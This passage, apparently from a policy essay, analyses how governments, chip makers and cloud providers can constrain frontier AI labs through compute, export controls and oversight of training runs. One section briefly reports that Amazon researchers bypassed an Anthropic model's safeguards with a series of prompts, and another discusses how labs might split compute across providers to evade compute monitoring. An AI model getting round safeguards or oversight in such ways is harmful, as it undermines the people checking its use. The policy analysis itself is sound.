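Abu Dhabi has other ties to OpenAI, however. In November 2026 the lab signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A government that is a lab's landlord, customer and shareholder can apply pressure in several ways at once. That pressure would also damage the government's own investment,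 so I'd expect it to make quiet requests well before open threats.

A lab is in the weakest position when its host country has paid for little of the data center, can manage without the lab's services and knows the lab can't run its work anywhere else. Few countries meet all three conditions now, but a small US ally with one large American-funded campus could come close if electricity became very scarce elsewhere.

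### Britain and Anthropic

Soon after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began, Britain tried to benefit from it. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly wrote to Dario Amodei to encourage the company to expand in the city. In April 2026, when Anthropic had a little over 200 people in London, it announced new offices in King's Cross with room for 800, according to Shehadi's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*.

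Anthropic had been planning to hire in London since at least September 2025, although the timing of the expansion suggests a link to the dispute. Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, told Shehadi that the dispute may have sped up the expansion and that the move might be a political signal to Washington. She thought the expansion could well have happened within a few years anyway, because of Britain's talent and lower corporation tax.

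If Anthropic filled the offices, it would have about 15 percent of its September 2026 workforce there. This would make it easier to keep researchers who can't or won't work in the US. It would not change the company's compute, because the announcement covered only office space. The same week, OpenAI said it would more than double its British workforce, days after withdrawing from a large data centre project in north-east England over energy costs and possible copyright laws.

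Britain therefore attracted staff from both labs but lost a data centre. Leicht would count the staff as progress, because hosting a lab's talent, like hosting its compute, gives a country some leverage over the lab. But employees can resign and move, so Britain has little leverage over Anthropic, and Anthropic gets little protection from being there.

### The Chinese case

Chinese companies have moved far more of their computing abroad than any American lab has, while remaining based in China. In October 2023 the US barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there rented the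 chips to Chinese customers.

Such chip rentals worked well for about three years, until the November 2026 rule on them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, then cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The Commerce Department now says its 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about past deals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with older Commerce guidance on cloud services. Whoever is right, data centre owners who thought they were obeying the law have to worry about penalties for chips they installed years ago.

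Moving the work abroad gave Chinese labs more time, but it didn't change who controlled the chips, and Beijing still had authority over the companies. US policy on chips inside China was hardly more stable than its policy on chips abroad. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US approved licences for 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, though it's unclear how many reached China. Chinese labs depended on decisions in Washington whether they bought chips for use at home or rented them in Malaysia.

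The US government would probably act faster against an American lab it was in dispute with. The Commerce Department took years to act against a practice that earned Nvidia and its customers a lot of money and involved many companies in several countries. Larch would be one company, and officials would know its name and where most of its compute was.

### Training one model at several sites

A lab can serve customers from scattered data centres fairly easily, because each site can run its own copy of the model. Training is harder to spread out. In the usual method, each group of chips processes different data, calculates how the weights should change, and averages its result with the other groups' before the next step, so all the groups have to wait for the exchange.

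Suppose Larch trains a model with a trillion weights at two sites, in Ohio and Norway, and each step takes 20 seconds of computation. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, after every step. A link that carries one terabit per second would need 16 seconds. If the chips did no work during the transfer, they would be idle 44 percent of the time. Distance adds little delay, since light travels through 6,000 kilometres of fibre in about a thirtieth of a second.

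Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, cuts the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. A site might take 500 steps before it sends the total change in its weights to the others. Larch's sites would then exchange data every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, and would be idle for less than 0.2 percent of the time. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can waste some of what each has learned. In the original tests, eight groups of chips did about as well as the usual method while communicating 500 times less, but the models were small.

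Prime Intellect, a start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train across three continents a model with 10 billion weights. It reported keeping the chips busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when they were all in the US.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google presented in 2026, removes much of the time that sites spend waiting for each other. Each site sends its updates when they are ready, and the others keep training in the meantime. If a site fails, the rest continue and it can rejoin later. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights this way across four US regions, over links of a few gigabits per second, far less than a dedicated connection between big data centres can carry. Frontier models are probably at least a hundred times larger, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method would work for them.

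In 2025 Epoch AI outlined a much larger example, a 10 GW training run over sites spanning thousands of kilometres. It judged the run technically feasible but expected developers to build campuses of several gigawatts before resorting to it. A single campus is simpler to operate and needs no long-distance links. Splitting a run makes sense mainly when no single place can supply enough electricity. The National expects splitting to raise costs in the UAE, because every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

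Asynchronous training helps a lab's independence because the run can survive the loss of a site. If Larch had five equal sites in five countries and one government closed its site, an asynchronous run would continue at four-fifths of its speed, and the remaining work would take 25 percent longer. Under the usual method, the whole run would stop until engineers reorganised it. But every site needs a full copy of the weights, so Larch would have to protect them from theft in five places. It would also be sending weights across borders every few hours, which the US could easily target if it brought back export controls on them.

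### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid host countries by putting chips in space. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Google's Project Suncatcher would link satellites carrying Google's own chips, and the company planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put one Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and used it to run and train small models.

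Putting data centres in space is attractive because solar panels in a suitable orbit are in sunlight almost all the time, and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. But there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C, facing empty space on both sides, gets rid of roughly 830 watts per square metre, so a 1 GW data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Radiators at 60°C would need about a third less area, but the chips would run hotter.

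The panels, radiators and computers all have to be launched. If together they weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be light, 1 GW would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At about $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the list price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, the launches would cost $15 billion. Google estimates that orbital data centres could compete with the energy costs of those on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which it thinks possible by the mid-2030s. The same gigawatt would then cost $2 billion to launch. Owners would also have to launch new satellites to replace failed or outdated chips.

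Even a cheap orbital data centre would be under some government's authority. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. American companies need a US licence to launch a rocket even from another country. A lab could set up a subsidiary in Luxembourg to own and register its satellites, but if it launched them on American rockets, US officials would review the payload first. Selling satellites already in orbit to a foreign parent company may also need US permission, because spacecraft are the only items whose change of ownership can count as an export under the EAR.

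## How much leverage do chip makers and cloud companies hold?

Cloud companies have the most leverage over any single frontier lab, because they can cut off its access to chips within hours. Companies further up the supply chain are harder to replace but can't easily single out one lab. ASML sells its machines to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If TSMC wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have to refuse chips to those designers and hurt all their other customers too. This kind of leverage is more useful to a government that wants to hold back a whole country.

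### The narrow points of the chain

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and its customers include TSMC and Intel, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but other governments can put pressure on the company through its suppliers. The machines' light source comes from San Diego, the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, and the laser that drives the light source from Trumpf, another German firm, according to LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*.

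A competitor starting from nothing would probably need more than a decade to build EUV machines that can mass-produce chips. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chip makers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen already had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. If ASML stopped deliveries, the effect would be slow, because TSMC could keep making chips on its existing machines until they needed parts or repairs.

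TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chip-making revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, had 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares include chips for phones and laptops. TSMC's share of leading AI chips is much higher because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on it.

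Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC, and the US can restrict who TSMC sells to through the foreign direct product rule. Moving chip production to Samsung or Intel would take roughly two to five years. Designers would have to redo each chip's layout for the new factory's process and test it again, and neither company could take on TSMC's volume without building new factories. TSMC's own first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to mass production, and its early wafers had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

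SK Hynix had 50 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had only 15 percent a year earlier, so buyers can shift a lot of business among the three within a year, but they can't turn to anyone else soon. Counterpoint forecasts that the main new memory factories won't start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026).

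South Korea's government has authority over companies with more than four-fifths of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory makers also have some power over chip designers, because the amount of memory they allocate to each designer limits how many chips that designer can sell. Nvidia is the largest buyer and Google's purchases are growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026).

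Among chip designers, Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for AI GPUs, according to Gizmodo. That figure excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are not GPUs. Nvidia's share of all AI compute is a little over 60 percent. The US government can give orders to all three companies.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Governments with most control | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
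| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands, US, Germany | More than ten years from scratch |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC, 72.5% | Taiwan, US | Two to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 50%; Samsung, 33%; Micron, 18% | South Korea, US | About a year within the three; 2028 or later for large new factories |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 60% | US | About a year to adapt to another designer's chips, if they are available |

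The times are rough estimates based on past projects, and they assume that no government blocks the substitute.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

The US can exert power over every stage of this chain, although lithography, chip-making and most memory production are centred in other countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments gain this kind of power. Companies in a global network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is cheapest, so a few hubs grow very large. A government that can give orders to a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it.

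Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing this. The "panopticon effect" is spying through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" is cutting people off from it. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, after pressure from the US.

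A government also needs laws and agencies that can use the hub. The US has had an export control bureaucracy for decades. The Netherlands is home to ASML, but it blocked the company's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Match Act, among other measures, to the annual defence bill. The Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that if an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country would not "simply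 be told what to do". He said he would urge Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle as Netherlands Vows to Resist Trump's* (Bakolia, 2026).

ASML's managers warn that more restrictions will make China develop its own machines faster. They have an interest in saying this, because China accounted for 23 percent of the company's €8.4 billion in machine sales in the third quarter. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market anyway.

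Moolenaar is probably right about Beijing's intentions, since China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the main controls. But the controls make Chinese substitutes easier to develop. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept a worse Chinese machine. Chinese toolmakers need customers to improve their products, and each new restriction gives them more. Foreign companies may also start avoiding American parts if using them lets Washington block their sales.

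Restrictions can still be worthwhile despite that drawback if the substitute takes long enough to develop. The Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China seven years ago and, as far as anyone has reported, China still can't mass-produce chips with one of its own.

### Cloud companies as regulators

Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud companies a role like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. Cloud companies would secure the systems labs use to train their models, record how much compute each customer used, verify that large customers were following the rules, and restrict those that broke them. Record keeping and verification would give a government something like the panopticon effect, and cutting off customers would give it the chokepoint effect.

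Suppose a law required a licence for training with more than 10^26 operations, and Larch, the imaginary lab in San Francisco, rented 50,000 chips for a training run. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 40 percent of that on average. After 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total would be

50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

The cloud company could make this estimate from its billing records and its measurements of how busy the chips were, without seeing Larch's code. If Larch had no licence, the cloud company could suspend its account.

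Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies could probably tell a large training run from other work, and that cutting off a customer was highly feasible. But they found that a cloud company couldn't check what data a customer was training on, or shut down one particular model, without seeing the customer's code or data. In June 2026 the US government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models and leave the older ones available. Amazon can restrict particular models for customers who buy Claude through its platform, because it knows which model they request. It would have more trouble doing this on chips that Anthropic rents and manages itself.

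A lab could also divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to file standardized reports that regulators can combine. They also found that the US government lacked clear authority to use cloud companies to stop an American lab's training. The executive order they hoped to build on is no longer in force, so a government that wanted this system would need new legislation.

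The scheme assumes that cloud companies will report honestly on their customers. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider with a financial stake in a lab might help it hide violations, since both profit from faster progress. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud companies and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. Google is the hardest case because it owns both the data centres and Google DeepMind. Under the proposal, it couldn't avoid the rules by classing its own lab's work as internal.

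A cloud company that competes with its customer is tempted to be too strict with it. Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, and either could eagerly report a rival's small violations or delay approving its training runs. An independent body would need to check these decisions and hear appeals quickly, because a delay of a few weeks could help the cloud company even if the lab won its appeal.

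### Amazon in March and June

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider and chip supplier when the lab's dispute with the Pentagon became public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth around that time, and the dispute came up. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to two people briefed on the meeting who are cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Other large investors also stayed silent in public.

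They may have still supported Anthropic while staying silent. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. But a lab shouldn't count on its suppliers to defend it in public, even if they have invested billions of dollars in it. Amazon, for example, also sells cloud services to the government and needs officials' goodwill in other parts of its business.

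Three months later Jassy had a much more active role. On 11 June he told senior officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department restricted the model the next day. Officials publicly credited only a "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

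It is unclear who started the testing. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details but said governments often seek its advice on security risks. Accounts of the next day also differ. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate.

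I see little reason to think Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor. It owns part of Anthropic, earns money when customers buy Claude through its cloud, and expects at least $110 billion in rent from the lab over ten years. A wish to help the government, or real concern about security, explains the warning better. Still, the episode shows that Amazon has leverage that doesn't depend on chips, because it could take its findings straight to senior officials, which few customers could have done. It didn't switch anything off, and its researchers reportedly bypassed the safeguards with only a series of prompts, as many customers could have.

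Heim and colleagues worried that an investor would hide a lab's problems, but here an investor reported one, which is mildly encouraging for their proposal. In June, however, nobody had set rules for how Amazon should test a customer's model, whom it should tell or how the customer could reply.

### Spreading the contracts

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced their dependence on any one supplier. In November 2025 Anthropic, which already rented compute from Amazon and Google, agreed to buy $30 billion of it from Microsoft. Microsoft and Nvidia in turn promised to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

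Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and then had the right to match other companies' offers until October of that year. When OpenAI got out of that arrangement, it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Within a week it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, which the two companies expanded by $100 billion in February 2026. OpenAI also has large contracts with Oracle, plans to install up to 6 GW of AMD's chips, and is designing its own chip with Broadcom.

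If Larch divided its compute equally among four cloud companies and one of them cut it off, Larch would lose a quarter of its capacity instead of all of it. It could also threaten to give its next contract to one of the other three. Dividing its compute would protect Larch from a commercial dispute but not from the US government, which could give the same order to all four companies. A shortage of memory or of TSMC's packaging would also affect all four.

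Using several kinds of chips makes a lab's engineering harder. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a lab that moves to a TPU or Trainium has to rewrite the parts of its code that control the chip most closely. It must then make that code fast and check that the model still answers equally well. Different chips round numbers and order calculations differently, which can cause errors that are hard to trace.

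Anthropic, which serves Claude on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, described such problems in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). In August 2025, a faulty setting on some of its servers with Google chips occasionally made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A separate bug in Google's software sometimes made the model miss the most likely next word. Engineers took weeks to distinguish these problems from a third that appeared around the same time.

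A large lab can afford to switch chips. Suppose Larch spends $4 billion a year on Nvidia chips and a rival offers equivalent chips for 25 percent less, which would save Larch $1 billion a year. Larch assigns 200 engineers to the switch for a year at $1 million each, or $200 million in total. For the first six months, the new chips do 30 percent less useful work than the old ones, which costs Larch another $600 million at its old rate of spending. The total is $800 million, so the switch would pay for itself in about ten months. Finding enough of the rival's chips could easily take longer. Nvidia's software therefore gives it some leverage over labs, but the shortage of chips probably gives it more.

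### When the supplier needs its customer

A supplier that builds for one customer also comes to depend on that customer. Amazon developed Trainium as an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic was Trainium's largest user in March 2026, according to Albergotti. If Amazon evicted Anthropic from the Indiana campus, it would have to find another tenant for about a gigawatt of chips that most companies have never programmed.

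The minimum payments in Anthropic's contract with Amazon average about $0.92 billion a month. At $2.08 of revenue for every dollar spent on compute, losing that capacity would cost Anthropic about $1.9 billion of revenue a month, or $1 billion after subtracting the payments it would stop making. If Anthropic needed a year to replace the capacity, its net loss would be about $12 billion. Amazon would lose about $5.5 billion in payments if it took six months to find a new customer, and $11 billion if it took a year.

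This leaves out the damage to Anthropic from falling behind its rivals and the fall in the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares. Even so, the two companies could hurt each other by similar amounts if both took a year to find a replacement. During a shortage of compute, Amazon would have more leverage because it would find a tenant much faster than Anthropic would find chips. A surplus would reverse this. Amazon also depends less on Anthropic since OpenAI agreed in February to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity.

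Oracle is more exposed. In September 2025 it reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, about $300 billion of it from OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI couldn't pay or moved its work elsewhere, Oracle would have spent heavily on data centres for a customer it couldn't easily replace. To win OpenAI's business, AMD agreed in October 2025 to let it buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can buy the shares as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels.

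TSMC also depends on AI customers, but not on any single lab. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68 percent of its $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If one lab failed, its rivals would probably want the chips. TSMC would suffer badly only if the whole AI industry cut its orders.

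A supplier is unlikely to cut off a large lab on its own initiative while the lab pays its bills. The supplier would lose the rent, risk a lawsuit for breach of contract and worry its other customers. A government order removes the legal risk and gives the supplier someone else to blame. So the US government holds most of the leverage in the cloud contracts.

### Could a lab use China's chips?

China is building the only supply chain intended to work without American permission. Its best-known product is Huawei's Ascend series of AI chips. SMIC makes them with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type that ASML could still sell to China after the Netherlands blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+.

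DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV light, so it can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC instead splits a pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer several times. Each extra exposure costs money and increases the chance of misalignment and defects.

Defects ruin a larger share of large AI chips than of smaller chips. In a simple model, the share of chips that work is *e* raised to the power −*A* × *D*, where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 percent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work, compared with 55 percent of AI chips measuring six. If the defect rate tripled, those shares would fall to 74 and 17 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its defect rates. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged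 parts.

Memory may be a tighter limit than fabrication. In the third quarter of 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading maker, had 9 percent of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory that includes high-bandwidth memory. Its share may fall further as Korean companies begin supplying a new generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). In Counterpoint's figures, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the whole high-bandwidth memory market after rounding, so any Chinese sales must be very small.

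Chinese developers have trained capable models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had used about 6,000 of them to train Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion weights. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei's hardware can support large training runs, but few outsiders can check how much extra work is needed to train on it.

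A lab outside China would struggle to get enough Huawei chips. The world had 20.2 million H100e of AI compute through 2025, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that the total doubles about every seven months. If that pace held, chip makers would add about 46 million H100e in 2026, including around 28 million from Nvidia. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia, which would be at most 1.1 million H100e. That is slightly less than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. To come close to that amount, a foreign lab would have to outbid Chinese labs for nearly all of Huawei's output.

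The US would also object. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips, even outside the US, could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology without a licence to produce them. A Canadian lab that relied on them could face penalties and lose access to American chips, banks and customers. It would also have to rewrite its software for Huawei's system.

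The lab would then depend on Beijing, which could stop deliveries of new chips. A company that left California to escape one government's demands would gain little by giving the Chinese government that power. Huawei's chips could be more useful to a lab that needed only a few thousand to keep serving existing customers after an American cutoff, if it had already tested its models on them and was willing to risk the penalties.

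Stricter controls on ASML could make even that fallback less reliable. The Match Act would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for the machines already in China. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chip makers might then take the machines apart and copy them, according to IO+. If they succeeded, Huawei's output could recover and keep growing without foreign help. But copying a machine with thousands of specialised parts is slow, and in the meantime SMIC could have trouble keeping its existing factories running.

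## Will compute stay scarce enough to serve as leverage?

Compute will probably stay scarce until at least 2028, because memory makers have already committed much of what they can produce before then. But it is getting harder for those who control the chips to keep a lab from reaching any particular capability, because better methods reduce the compute needed each year. They should be able to keep a lab from the frontier for longer, provided its rivals can keep adding chips.

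### The same gain helps everyone

In 2017, training a model to correctly label 93 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and describes two effects. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including the richest, gets more performance for the same money.

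The biggest spender reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has developed something better.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years (10^26 / 3^3). At sixfold a year, it will take about 4.6 × 10^23. But training compute for the most compute-intensive models has also increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, training runs of 10^26 FLOP would grow to 1.25 × 10^28 in three years, thousands of times what that capability would then require.

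If a government limits the imaginary lab Larch to 10^25 FLOP per training run to keep it from that capability, Larch has a tenth of the compute it needs. It reaches the capability once efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 25 months at 3× a year and 15 months at 6×. Limiting compute therefore only delays when a lab reaches a fixed capability, and the delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster.

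Faster algorithmic progress doesn't weaken the government's leverage over a lab's place at the frontier if every lab can use the new methods. Suppose the government freezes Larch at 10^26 FLOP while its rivals' compute budgets grow fivefold a year from the same level. After three years, the rivals have 125 times Larch's compute, and efficiency gains don't narrow that gap because every lab gets them.

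Faster efficiency gains still shorten Larch's lag in time. If efficiency improves 3× a year, Larch's compute is worth 27 times as much after three years. Its rivals gain 3 × 5 = 15-fold a year, so they had made the same improvement after 1.2 years, and Larch is about 21 months behind. If efficiency improves 6× a year, Larch is 17 months behind. Either lag would be ruinous for a company that sells access to the best models.

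Pilz and colleagues point out that a performance ceiling would let Larch catch up. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. Some uses of language models may reach a similar ceiling, but a lab that hopes to automate research is unlikely to run out of harder problems soon.

Some direct evidence suggests that compute determines which developers lead. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the industry, and each developer's own methods. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, and some developers got up to 61 times as much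 out of their compute as others.

The frontier figure is probably too high. The comparison's best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 months before. The leading model's compute also grows roughly 5,000-fold in two years, far faster than fivefold a year. And the data end before most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, even if compute's share were much smaller, a lab with a hundredth of its rivals' chips would be hopelessly behind.

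### How fast does a capability get cheaper?

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that allowed methods to improve over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3× to 1.8×. They looked only at pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, and labs have since gained a lot from the training that follows it.

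For the 6× figure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *b* is the quality of the methods and *k* is how much extra compute helps. To find *k*, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share their methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

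Enough data was available for only three model families, all Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimate is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone. Because *k* is the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute followers need to match a leader's past results falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the AI safety organisation where Barnett works. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a trend line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute to date. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The author's own guess is 20× a year,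 with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

Some of those lines pass through only two or three models. One implies a gain of 30,000× a year and another 2×. A critic of MIRI's full post suspected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because reasoning models save training compute by using more inference. But the critic and the author agreed that 3× was too low a figure for catching up, and the critic's own forecast for the following year was about 13×.

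Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author guesses 10×, with a range of 2× to 50×. Labs seldom disclose their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a couple of years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods and fill the gaps with assumptions. An earlier paper by the same author assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

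More recent work hasn't settled on the high figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pooled four estimates and found that the training and inference measurements agreed, at a little under 3× a year.

The table applies four of these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It uses the same chips as the earlier licensing example.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed for a 30-day run |
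|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10^26 | 48,000 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 | 220 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's newsletter | 10^23 | 48 |
| 20× | MIRI | 1.25 × 10^22 | 6 |

The last two rows are hard to believe as forecasts. A rate of 10× a year would mean methods improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. The newsletter's author suspects that better data explains much of the gain. DistilBERT, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Such savings are possible only if someone has already trained the larger model. A lab cut off from its rivals' models as well as from chips would therefore catch up more slowly than MIRI's figures suggest.

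Scale may explain much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found experimentally that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. This change accounts for 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at the largest sizes considered. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for larger models are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, the calculation for Larch was too favorable. The efficiency gains wouldn't fully cancel, because rivals with more chips would gain more from the same invention.

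### Rules set at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed both thresholds.

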